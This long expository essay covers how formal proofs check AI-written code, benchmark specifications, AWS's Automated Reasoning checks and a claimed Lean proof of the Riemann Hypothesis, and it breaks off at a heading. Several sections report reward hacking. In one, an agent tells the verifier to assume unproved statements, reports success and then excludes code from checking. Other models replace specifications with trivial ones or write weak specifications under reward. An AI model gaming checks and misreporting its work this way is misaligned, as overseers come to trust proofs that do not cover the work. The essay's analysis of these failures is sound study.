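2. The specification concerns the function that works out how large the axes must be. Given a list of points, it must return limits xmin, xmax, ymin and ymax such that every point lies within them and each limit touches at least one point.
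3. The code goes through the points and widens the limits whenever a point lies outside them.
4. The proof, which Lean checks, shows that the code meets the specification for every list of points. It assumes that an existing matplotlib function returns all the points when asked to.

If the code didn't update ymin, some list of points would produce wrong limits, so no correct proof would exist. Lean would also reject a proof that skipped a step, even if the code were right. But Lean receives only the specification, the code and the proof, not the user's report, so it can't detect a mistake in step 2. For example, if the specification left out the condition that each limit touches a point, limits a million times too wide would satisfy it, and the histogram would shrink to a dot.

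Even the last two steps are safe only if the agent can't change the specification. Bursuc and colleagues looked for several ways of cheating, such as replacing the required result with "true", which every program satisfies, or telling the verifier to accept a statement without proof. They stopped the models from editing the specification and rejected answers that contained commands to skip a proof.

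### Why proofs may become common

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to bring formal verification into ordinary software development, mainly by cutting its cost. By 2009, verifying seL4 had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or half a day's work and 23 lines of proof for each line of code. For most software, bugs cost less than a proof like that would. But language models are getting good at writing proofs, and a proof checker rejects the invalid ones. Kleppmann also expects demand for verification to grow, since people who don't want to read AI-written code could ask for a proof instead.

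Bertrand Meyer, who created the programming language Eiffel, argues in *AI for software engineering* (2025) that language models return likely answers, which isn't good enough for large systems because small error rates compound. If a system has N modules and each is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the whole system is correct with probability pᴺ. With p = 0.999, that is about 37% for a thousand modules and under 1% for five thousand. Meyer wants people and models to develop specifications and code together in small steps, with a verifier checking the code against the specification after each step.

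Kleppmann and Meyer both expect specifications to be a hard part of proving AI-written code correct, but they disagree about how hard. Kleppmann thinks that writing a specification takes expertise but is vastly easier than writing a proof by hand. He thinks AI could help translate ordinary language into specifications, and he calls the risk of losing subtleties manageable. Meyer thinks that formal requirements are as hard to develop as programs. He argues that human programmers use common sense to fill gaps in their instructions, while generated code may implement a faulty specification exactly. He adds that a model can hallucinate a specification as easily as a program.

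Meyer's arithmetic also applies to specifications. Suppose proofs guaranteed that each of a thousand modules met its specification, and each specification was right with probability 0.999. The chance that all the specifications were right would still be 37%.

### How often the proofs succeed

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications from programming exercises, software documentation and earlier benchmarks, and used language models to translate many of them between languages. In September 2025, they reported results for nine models on the main set of 6,861. The models usually had five attempts at each task and could see the verifier's error messages. The share of tasks solved by at least one model was 82% in Dafny (a language with a built-in verifier), 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. The best single model in each solved 68%, 31% and 18%, respectively.

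The researchers also inspected random samples of the successes by hand. The specification was too weak in roughly 9% of them, and the translation was poor in another 15%. So in about a quarter of the successes, the model had solved a different task from the one intended.

The success rates went out of date quickly. The Lean tasks included CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming problems, and the nine models together had solved 13 of them. In Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, the best of three AI agents solved 105. These agents used newer models, but they could also search Lean's library and work on a proof for much longer, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better models. The results still support Kleppmann's view that writing the proof will soon stop being the main obstacle, at least for short programs.

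### Specifications that people wrote

Each CLEVER problem has an English description and a reference specification that people wrote in Lean. Sosso and colleagues concluded that 80 of the 161 references were wrong, and that one more problem relied on a faulty definition. They based this on the agents' reports and checked the strongest agent's work themselves. They sent every finding to the benchmark's developers, who accepted all of them.

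In 48 of the 80 references, the error came from expressing a condition wrongly in Lean. The most common mistake was to write "and" where the meaning was "if … then". Suppose a function should return the largest entry of a list, provided that the list isn't empty. The correct specification is

the list is not empty → the result is its largest entry

which requires nothing for an empty list. With "and" in place of the arrow, the specification requires that the list not be empty. No program can control that, so no program satisfies the specification for all inputs. Elsewhere, people had misread the description, or had written a specification that was too weak.

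Some of the faulty references therefore made a proof impossible, but many did not:

| Model behind the agent | Proofs against 78 sound references | Proofs for 81 problems with a faulty reference or definition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70 | 34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72 | 33 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53 | 24 |

(The remaining two problems were impossible for other reasons. One of them depends on the Collatz conjecture, which nobody has proved.)

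Nearly a third of each agent's successful proofs were thus correct proofs against a faulty reference. Some of that code may still match the description, but the proofs do not show that it does. The agents were more likely to succeed when the error made the reference weaker. The proof attempts exposed about half of the faulty references, because the agents could explain why no proof was possible.

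CLEVER's specifications are a few lines long and were written by people for a benchmark of verified code. If half of them contain errors, Kleppmann's word "manageable" seems optimistic, even when people do the translating.

### The FrodoKEM encoder

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a larger project at the German security company secunet, in which AI agents wrote cryptographic and network software in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for verification. The agents worked from published standards and wrote the specifications, the code, the tests and the annotations that guide the verifier. Philipp gave general directions and reviewed the specifications. The verifier proved all 49,280 statements it had to check.

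For the AES cipher and a few other components, these statements show that the code computes the right function. For most of the rest, they show only that the program has no run-time errors, such as numeric overflow or access outside an array. FrodoKEM, which has the same purpose as ML-KEM, was in the second group.

One step of FrodoKEM spreads a message over the 64 entries of a table. Each entry receives B bits of the message. If those bits represent the number k, the entry becomes

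k · q / 2ᴮ

where q is a fixed power of two. The value of B depends on the security level, but the agent's code always used two bits.

| Version | Bits per entry in the standard | Message length in bits | Room at two bits per entry | No run-time errors | Published test values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrodoKEM-640 | 2 | 128 | 128 | proved | match |
| FrodoKEM-976 | 3 | 192 | 128 | proved | don't match |
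| FrodoKEM-1344 | 4 | 256 | 128 | proved | don't match |

At the highest level, q is 65,536 and B should be 4, so k = 3 should become 3 · 65,536 / 16 = 12,288. With B = 2, the same k becomes 49,152. Both numbers fit into 16 bits, so the wrong one causes no run-time error, and the proof is correct.

A specification that would have ruled out this error is

for every message and every i from 0 to 63, entry i = kᵢ · q / 2ᴮ, with B as the standard prescribes

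A program that always uses two bits violates this specification at the two higher levels, so the verifier could not have proved it correct. But the agent would also have written the specification, and if it had misread the standard and put B = 2 into both the specification and the code, the proof would have succeeded. The published test values revealed the error because someone else had calculated them, but they did not reveal it at the lowest level.

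By Philipp's own summary, FrodoKEM had proofs only about run-time errors. The specification didn't cover what the encoder should compute, so it was more incomplete than wrong, although Philipp describes the case as a correct proof of a wrong specification.

The agent made a similar error with SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers. The standard derives each key by hashing K, H, X and a session number in that order, but the agent swapped H and X. The code passed verification, and the opening exchange with another SSH program worked. The first encrypted message then failed because the other program had derived a different key. Two copies of the agent's program would have derived the same wrong key, so testing one against the other would not have revealed the error.

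Philipp estimates that the agents reduced the human work by a factor of 20 to 40. He bases this on FrodoKEM, which took about six hours of human supervision, while a junior developer had needed six weeks for a comparable version. Both versions were proved only to be free of run-time errors, so the estimate is weak evidence of how much work it takes to prove that code computes the right thing.

### Weak specifications and rewards for passing

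The agent in Philipp's project also tried to avoid difficult proofs. When it could not prove some statements about another key-agreement method, it told the verifier to assume them and reported success. Philipp noticed and forbade this. Later, the agent excluded parts of the code from verification, which is harder to forbid because it is sometimes legitimate.

Training can also teach a model to write weak specifications. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to write specifications for existing Dafny programs. At first, they rewarded a model when its output was valid Dafny and the verifier accepted it. The share of accepted specifications rose, but their quality fell, because the model left out conditions that were hard to prove and wrote trivial ones instead.

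The researchers then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. Let P be the reference's precondition, which states what must hold of the input, and Q its postcondition, which states what must hold of the result. Let P′ and Q′ be the model's versions. The model earned the extra reward if the verifier could prove both

P ⇒ P′

P ⇒ (Q′ ⇒ Q)

The first condition stops the model from excluding inputs that the reference covers. The second stops it from writing a weaker guarantee about the result than the reference gives. For a sorting program, "the output is in order" would fail the second condition if the reference also required the output to be a rearrangement of the input. A postcondition that no result can satisfy would pass the second condition, since a contradiction implies everything, but the verifier would then reject the program for not meeting it.

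This stopped the decline in quality but slightly reduced the number of accepted specifications. However, another language model had written the references, and people only spot-checked the results. The model being trained also wrote each specification from the code, not from a request, so if the code has a bug, an accurate specification of that code can make the bug a requirement.

Requirements can also be lost without any such reward. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (Farchi, 2026), an AI translated a description of bank transfers into Z, a formal notation. The description required the payer to own the account that the money comes from, but the translation omitted this requirement. Farchi had a proof that transfers never change the total amount of money, because one balance falls by the same amount that another rises. This is also true when somebody takes money from a stranger's account,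 so the proof did not reveal the omission. Farchi found it while reading the translation. His corrected version still allows a request to transfer money from an account to itself, which it requires to leave that account with two different balances at once. Nobody proved that the generated banking code meets the specification.

### SWE-Proof: specifications for real repairs

Bug reports usually don't describe what a program should do as precisely as short exercises and cryptographic standards do. Ma and colleagues used the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which each ask for a change to an open-source Python project. For every task, a language model wrote a specification and an implementation with a proof. This model could see the developers' repair and the hidden tests, unlike the agent that the researchers tested later. The researchers then used automatic checks and other language models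 to look for faults in the model's work.

The researchers gave the tasks to an agent that used Claude Opus 4.8. They repeated the proof experiments with three different verifiers, so those results appear below as ranges.

| What the agent had, besides the report and the code | Tasks on which its repair passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| The places in the code that need changing | 88.2% |
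| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| A verifier and the prepared specification | 94.0–96.2% |

To find out what the hidden tests missed, a language model wrote further tests for each repair that had passed without help, looking for inputs on which the repair behaved differently from the developers' version. This second round reduced the share of the 500 repairs that passed from 85.0% to 58.2%. The paper states that it overturned 26.8% of the repairs that had passed, but 26.8 is the drop in percentage points. The second round actually overturned nearly 32% of them. Some of the overturned repairs may still be acceptable, since a bug report can leave open exactly what a program should do. The second round also relied on additional testing rather than proof.

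The prepared specifications raised the average pass rate by about ten points, to 95.1%. About three of those points came from knowing where to make the change. The rest may not require formal language, because a structured English specification raised the rate to 97.8%. Ma and colleagues argue that the formal versions are still better. Hardly any repairs made with formal specifications failed when verification was also required, while the pass rate for repairs made with the English specification fell by 17.8 points after a search for differences from the developers' repair. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the two checks are different. A repair can meet a formal specification and still differ from the developers' version where the specification leaves the behaviour open.

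The agent gained nothing from writing its own specification. In a separate experiment, only 56% of such specifications passed an audit by three language models. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was that a specification covered only part of the behaviour required by the report. It might describe one function correctly but omit another that also needed changing.

Yet in about 85% of the tasks, the agent's repair passed the hidden tests and its implementation was proved to meet the agent's own specification. About half of the specifications for successful repairs failed the audit, compared with 92% of those for unsuccessful ones. An agent that overlooks part of a task will probably leave it out of the specification too, so the proof won't cover it.

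### Tests as specifications

A set of tests is also a specification, and it can be wrong in two ways. The tests may accept a program that does not do what was requested, or reject one that does.

The "Verified" in SWE-bench Verified refers to a 2024 screening in which OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. Three people examined each task, and 500 tasks remained. The developers who made the original repairs also wrote the tests, so the tests sometimes fit those repairs better than the problem descriptions.

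On 23 February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not solve them consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests insisted on details of the implementation that the description did not mention. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair failed if its author had chosen another name.
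- In 26 tasks, the tests required additional behaviour. In one, the developers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.
- The other 7 tasks had various other problems.

The sample consisted of difficult tasks, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks have no faults, the 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the 500.

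OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter name that the description did not mention, and the model remembered it from the project's release notes. A high score can therefore mean that a model already knows requirements that the task descriptions leave out. OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's later *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

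SWE-Proof's prepared specifications are meant to guarantee that a repair passes the hidden tests. When the tests cover three bugs but the description mentions only one, the specification has to cover all three. Part of the gain from a "correct" specification may therefore have come from telling the agent about requirements that nobody could have inferred from the description.

### Who chose the specification

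An agent allowed to choose S can always choose a specification like Ladkin's TRUE, which every program satisfies. The number of proofs it completes means little unless someone else has checked what the specifications require.

| Work | Who wrote the specification | Who wrote the code |
|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | People and language models | Language models |
| Sosso and colleagues, reference specifications | People | AI agents |
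| Sosso and colleagues, agents' own specifications | AI agents | The same agents |
| Philipp | AI agents, with human review | The same agents |
| Yan and colleagues | The model in training | Mostly a language model, from existing Python programs |
| Farchi | A person, then an AI as translator | An AI |
| Ma and colleagues, prepared specifications | A language model that had seen the repair and the tests | An AI agent |
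| Ma and colleagues, agent's own specifications | An AI agent | The same agent |
| SWE-bench Verified | Project developers, as tests that other people screened | The AI system under test |

An agent that writes its own specification can write one that fits the task, rather than one that is easy to satisfy. In a further experiment by Sosso and colleagues, the agents wrote a specification from each CLEVER description, then code, then a proof. Excluding four impossible problems, the Claude agent succeeded on 96% with a specification judged to be a reasonable reading of the description, compared with 90% for the agent using GPT-5.4 and 75% for the one using Kimi K2.5. The agents themselves judged what was reasonable, but the researchers inspected the Claude agent's work and found its judgements reliable.

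The difference from the 56% in SWE-Proof is probably due more to the requests than to the agents. A CLEVER description covers a single function and explains most of what it should do. A bug report may mention a symptom in one place when the fix requires changes in several others, and the agent has to work out what the report leaves out.

Even short descriptions can be ambiguous. For 13 CLEVER problems, the reference specification was sound, but the agents' specifications never matched it because the description allowed more than one reading. Most such disagreements concerned inputs at the edge of what the function was supposed to handle. A program can be proved correct under either reading, and only the person who made the request knows which one they meant.

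## Chatbot answers checked against a formalised policy

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks to companies that want proofs about what a chatbot tells their customers and staff. It is part of Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's set of safeguards for language models. In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), AWS promised "a verifiable proof" that a model's response is accurate. The service can prove only that a formal translation of the response follows from a formal translation of the customer's policy. Language models do both translations and can get either wrong. When a program is verified, only the description of what it should do needs translating, because the program is already in a formal language.

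### From a policy to a result

The customer uploads a document, such as a staff handbook, and language models extract variables and rules from it. In an example from AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the variable isFullTime is true or false, tenureMonths is a whole number, and one of the rules is

isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12 → eligibleForParentalLeave

Suppose a full-time employee with 18 months of service asks whether she can take parental leave, and the chatbot says yes. The service then does three things:

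1. Several language models independently translate the question and answer into the policy's variables. The premises are isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18, and the claim is eligibleForParentalLeave = true.
2. The service compares the translations. The share of models that agree is the confidence score, and the customer decides how high it must be.
3. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once, looks for a case in which the rules and premises hold but the claim is false. There is none, so the claim is proved.

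The rules are thus the specification, the premises are the assumptions, and the translated claim stands in for the chatbot's actual words. The service can return seven results, most of which AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* illustrates with a leave policy:

| Result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The rules and premises imply the claim | Leave requires a year's service, and the answer grants it after 18 months |
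| INVALID | The rules and premises contradict the claim | The answer grants it after three months |
| SATISFIABLE | They neither imply nor contradict it | Leave also requires a form, which the answer doesn't mention |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises contradict each other or the rules, or the rules conflict | An employee claims to be both full-time and part-time |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | Too few translations agree | "Can they take leave?", without saying who "they" are |
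| TOO_COMPLEX | The text exceeds the service's processing limits | An answer makes hundreds of connected claims |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | The policy's variables can't express some or all of the text | A question about the weather |

The solver has to rule out IMPOSSIBLE before it can report VALID, because contradictory premises imply every claim.

A VALID result covers only what the variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The claim may be marked VALID if no variable records whether a note is genuine. The service can list parts of the text that it failed to translate, but it doesn't block anything, so the customer's own software has to handle each result.

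### An invented leave policy

The following case is invented, except for the rule above. A company's handbook grants parental leave "after one year of full-time work", and the service has translated this into that rule, which requires more than 12 months.

Dana has worked there for 18 months, the first 12 part-time and the last six full-time. She tells the chatbot this and asks whether she can take parental leave, and it says yes. All the translations give isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18. Since 18 is more than 12, the result is VALID. But the answer is wrong under the handbook, because Dana has worked full-time for only six months.

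The solver applied the rule correctly, but the rule differs from the handbook. The rule requires the employee to work full-time now and to have been employed for more than a year, while the handbook requires her to have worked full-time for a year. The service might list her part-time year among the premises it couldn't translate, which would warn anyone who read the list.

The rule also gets the boundary wrong, because it requires more than 12 months, while most people would say that twelve completed months make a year. If tenureMonths counts only complete months, as AWS recommends, an employee who has always worked full-time must wait until she has completed thirteen. AWS's examples are inconsistent, since *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* describes the requirement as "at least 12 months". At exactly 12 months, the service can prove neither "yes" nor "no", because the rule doesn't cover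 people who fail its condition. If the translation had made leave available only to people who meet the condition, the service would return VALID for "no, not yet", even though that answer is wrong.

A reviewer could find the boundary error with the service's test generator, which proposes combinations of values that the formalised rules allow. One such combination is a full-time employee with 12 months of service who isn't eligible, and anyone who knows the handbook would reject it.

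The generator can't expose the error in Dana's case, because it only combines existing variables, and "full-time, 18 months, eligible" looks correct. The reviewer has to compare the rule with its source sentences, which the service links to it, and ask what each variable records. Or they could write a test question about somebody who switched from part-time to full-time, and see that the wrong answer passes.

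A better rule would be

fullTimeMonths ≥ 12 → eligibleForParentalLeave

With this rule, the "yes" to Dana changes from VALID to only SATISFIABLE. To make it INVALID, the company needs a second rule that denies leave to everyone with fewer than 12 full-time months. That rule isn't quite in the handbook, though most readers would assume it. AWS's example of an INVALID answer in the table relies on the same assumption.

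### What the 99% counts

When AWS made the service generally available, it claimed "up to 99% verification accuracy" in *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (June 2026), it claimed "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses". AWS does not explain in either announcement what it counted to get these figures.

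The best evidence is a paper by the company's own researchers, An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. They report "soundness" above 99%, as did the paper's first version, which Bayless, Buliani and colleagues posted three months after the release. This is probably the figure behind the claim, though AWS doesn't confirm it. They define soundness as

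1 − (wrong answers declared VALID) / (all answers checked)

In logic, a sound method never proves anything false. Here soundness is a rate. A checker that rejects every answer scores 100%, and one that approves every answer scores 99% if the chatbot is right 99% of the time. An and colleagues acknowledge that a checker can score higher by refusing to decide, so they also report recall, the share of correct answers that the service approves.

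The evaluation used a set of questions about policy documents with answers by human annotators. Wrong answers were made from the right ones by removing conditions, reversing claims or merging contradictory conditions, which gave 377 valid answers and 186 others. Language models don't always return the same translation, so each answer was checked three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. The rules had been extracted automatically, and nobody had corrected them.

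| Checker | Wrong answers approved | Soundness | Approvals that were right | Correct answers approved | All decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS service, three translations must agree | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% | 42.4% |
| AWS service, one translation | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% | 50.2% |
| Three model judges must agree | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% | 52.9% |
| One model judge with extended reasoning | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% | 67.0% |
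| Approve everything (calculated) | 558 | 67.0% | 67.0% | 100% | 67.0% |

"Accuracy" normally means the figure in the last column, where the service scores 42.4%, lower than a checker that approves every answer. "Detecting correct responses" seems to describe the column before it, where the service approves about one in seven correct answers. About one in 18 of the answers it declared VALID was incorrect.

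The 99.4% figure measures the whole process, because the labels come from people's reading of the documents, not from the extracted rules. The solver's logic is a small part of the risk. Requiring three translations to agree reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10 with the same solver and rules, so many of the errors must have come from translation.

However, models can agree on an unfaithful translation if they all misread a sentence in the same way. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, studied this for security requirements at AWS. Choosing the translation that most candidates agreed on was unsafe in 5 of 20 cases that experts judged. The service's default is stricter and requires all three translations to agree, but Dana would get the wrong result even if they did.

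An and colleagues had people spend several hours correcting the rules extracted from Ryanair's refund policy, then compared results before and after the corrections on 62 test cases. Wrong approvals fell from two to none, and the share of correct answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. The improvement was measured partly on cases that people had used to correct the rules; only about a third had not been used this way. The policy's text also left some questions unanswered. It offers a possible refund if departure is delayed by at least five hours, but it is unclear whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim it, and only the airline can settle that.

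The researchers defend the low recall by arguing that a wrong approval does more harm than an unnecessary referral to a human. That seems right for a bank or an insurer, but staff would have a lot of referrals to deal with. The service can also send its reasons back to the chatbot, which then revises its answer. On policies from six businesses, this raised the share of VALID answers from 9% to 46% in three rounds. The service itself judged the revised answers, so the increase doesn't show how many were correct.

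These are AWS's own tests, and its extended set of questions is not public, so outsiders can't repeat them. In a small trial reported in *The cure?* (2025), the consultancy tecRacer invented a company that insures against mythical creatures and asked whether basic insurance covers 51 zombies. The answer "no" was rated VALID in one run and TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS in another. tecRacer describes the data as identical, although the printed questions differ slightly ("hold" in one, "held" in the other). A handful of questions is too few to estimate error rates reliably, but the trial shows that ending with a proof doesn't make the process repeatable.

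### Compared with another model as judge

A company could instead ask a second language model whether an answer follows the policy. In AWS's tests, 5.6% of the service's approvals were wrong, compared with 7.6% for the three language models used as judges. There were so few errors that this difference could be chance. The service made far fewer wrong approvals in total, mostly because it approved far fewer answers. Each of the service's checks takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

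The solver has a clearer advantage when several rules interact. An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax applies to "the final expense". Visitors may pay up to half the fee with credits, which cost 60 cents each and are worth a dollar, but using them reduces the senior discount to 25%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit, and the chatbot answers no.

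Without credits: (37.50 × 0.60 + 10) × 1.1 = $35.75

With credits, the fee before tax is 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = $38.125. She can cover $15 of it with credits that cost her $9, and pay the remaining $23.125 in cash:

With 15 credits: (9 + 23.125) × 1.1 = $35.34

The visitor can therefore get in. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, accepted the answer "no" because they assumed that the smaller discount made credits a bad deal. The service returned SATISFIABLE and gave buying credits as a counterexample to "no". That result depends on applying the tax to the amount the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the full fee of $38.125, the visit would cost $35.94 with credits, and "no" would be correct. The solver compared every way of paying, but it could not determine which amount the park meant to tax.

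The service also names the rules and values its proof used, whereas a model judge's explanation may not describe how it reached its verdict. A reviewer can check the rules and correct a faulty one for all later answers. For Ryanair, an IMPOSSIBLE result revealed that one extracted rule denied refunds to everyone who missed a flight that operated, while another granted them to passengers who had been refused boarding.

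The order of the rules can't affect a proof, whereas *LPG* (2026) reports that reordering a list of policies changed the accuracy of one type of model-based checker by up to 7.4 percentage points.

Part of the benefit may come from writing the rules down clearly, which would also help a model judge. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a study of another policy checker, accuracy rose from 76.1% to 84.4% when the policy text came with a more precise rule. When An and colleagues gave their three judges the extracted rules instead of the documents, wrong approvals fell from 26 to 18, but correct approvals also fell from 304 to 259.

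The difference between the methods was larger when a chatbot could keep revising its answers until the checker approved them. The test set included 14 questions that the documents don't answer. After up to ten revisions, the AWS service approved an answer to one of these questions, the three judges to nine, and a single judge to all 14. The service was also much stricter with the other questions, and by the end had approved only 23.6% of all answers, compared with 77.6% for the three judges. But strictness matters more when a chatbot can retry, because it has many chances to find wording that a lenient judge accepts.

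## The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis: what was certified

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website. He claimed that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to settle since 1859. Such claims appear every year, and almost all are wrong. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes what Alpöge released in place of a paper, which was about 17 million lines of uncommented Lean code in 175,187 files. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared their "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

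The specification for this proof was unusually strong, whereas in the chatbot service and much of the AI-written code it was the weak point. It is one line long, and someone else wrote it well before the proof existed. It concerns a mathematical function rather than a model of an aircraft or a C program, which could be inaccurate, so Fetzer's objection applies only to the computers that ran the checks.

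### The hypothesis

For a number s greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

At s = 2 this equals π²/6, or about 1.645. Leonhard Euler found that multiplying the factors 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ) for every prime p gives the same value, which is why the function is so closely related to the primes.

Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Each can be drawn as a point in a plane, with a, the real part, measured horizontally. The sum has a value only where the real part is greater than 1. But the function can be continued smoothly, in the strict sense of complex analysis, in exactly one way to the rest of the plane except the point s = 1, where the sum becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … and grows without limit.

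The continued function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathematicians call these zeros trivial because they are easy to find. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, which would put them on one vertical line. The two of these closest to the horizontal axis are at about 1/2 ± 14.13i.

The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes can differ from a smooth estimate. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate is about 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the error in the estimate for primes up to x is less than √x · ln x for every x ≥ 3. For large x, this bound is a tiny fraction of the number of primes.

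### Four questions to ask

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in formalised mathematics, published a blog post called "And the proof is checked in Lean". It gave four criteria for claims of this kind: the statement is right, the code compiles, the code proves exactly that statement, and the proof is valid and does not exploit a flaw in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities organised their certification around these criteria.

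How carefully a Lean proof must be checked depends on who wrote it. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may be written to deceive the user or attack the computer. It groups AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed with the malicious ones. Nobody accused Alpöge or Claude of cheating, but no person could review 17 million lines, so the checks had to work even if the code was malicious.

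### Is the statement right?

Mathlib's definition, which Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* reproduces, makes a claim about every complex number s. It has three conditions and a conclusion:

if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not a negative even integer, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

The left column of the table gives the Lean code for each clause.

| Clause | In words | What a mistake here would do |
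|---|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s: | With real numbers only, the statement would be easy to prove, because all real zeros are trivial ones |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if s is a zero of zeta, | Without this condition, the statement would be false, since most numbers have some other real part |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s is not −2, −4, −6 or any further trivial zero, | Without it, the statement would be false, since −2 is a zero and its real part is −2 |
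| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1, | Without it, the truth of the statement could depend on a meaningless value |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is 1/2. | If Lean took 1/2 as a division of whole numbers, which drops the remainder, it would be 0 |

The real part of s is a real number, so Lean treats 1/2 as a real number too, and the last mistake doesn't occur. The third clause has n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0.

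David Loeffler, who formalised the zeta function, originally announced a version of the hypothesis without the fourth clause, s ≠ 1. A function in Lean has to return something for every input, so where mathematicians leave an expression undefined, a library supplies an arbitrary "junk value". For example, 1/0 is 0 by the usual convention. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that Loeffler's version also covered s = 1, where the zeta function is undefined, as Loeffler and Stoll (2025) recount in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. If the junk value there had happened to be 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and Lean's "Riemann Hypothesis" would have been trivially false.

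Nobody had chosen the value. Loeffler's construction includes a step that subtracts 1/(1 − s), and at s = 1 that becomes 1/0. Working out the consequence took a long calculation, with the result

ζ(1) = (γ − ln 4π) / 2 ≈ −0.98

where γ is a constant of about 0.577. Loeffler and Stoll report a proof in Lean that this value isn't zero. The versions with and without s ≠ 1 are therefore equivalent, and the clause is redundant. It is still worth having, since it lets people see that the definition is right without knowing about the calculation.

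Mathlib defines the zeta function in several steps, and the definition could contain an error. However, Mathlib also contains proofs that the function satisfies Euler's product formula, that ζ(2) = π²/6, and that ζ(s) and ζ(1 − s) are related by Riemann's functional equation. A wrongly defined function would be unlikely to satisfy all three.

### An older definition by another author

Loeffler announced the main groundwork for the definition in March 2023 (Loeffler 2023, *Riemann zeta*), and the formal statement was in Mathlib by the time he and Stoll described it in 2025. Alpöge dates his own work to between 6 October and 16 November 2026, so Loeffler couldn't have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. Neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote the statement, so they couldn't have left a requirement out of both the statement and the proof, as agents did with their own specifications in SWE-Proof.

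An AI system can search even an old definition for a mistake that makes a conjecture easy to prove or disprove, so age alone did not make the definition trustworthy. Loeffler and Stoll warned in 2025, using their own slip as the example, that mathematicians might believe an AI had settled a conjecture when it had only exploited an oversight in some uninteresting corner case. The older definition was useful because number theorists had read and corrected it while nothing depended on the outcome. According to Maier, people in the community also reread the definitions by hand after the release.

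### Does the code compile?

When Lean compiles a file, it translates what the author typed into the kernel's language, and the kernel checks the result. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the whole library without errors. They all obtained the same export file, which lists definitions, statements and proof steps in a form that other programs can read. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files and kept a public log of this and later checks. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

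The library's only outside dependency is Mathlib. Its copy of Mathlib needed checking, because anyone who could edit it could change the definition of the Riemann Hypothesis. According to Maier, the files matched the official ones byte for byte.

Compiling is a weak test on its own. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and compiles the file with only a warning. Lean code can also run arbitrary commands on the computer that compiles it, and according to the manual, no later check on a compromised machine can be trusted. The volunteers therefore compiled the library again in a sandbox, cut off from the network and the rest of the machine, and got exactly the same export.

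### Does it prove exactly that statement?

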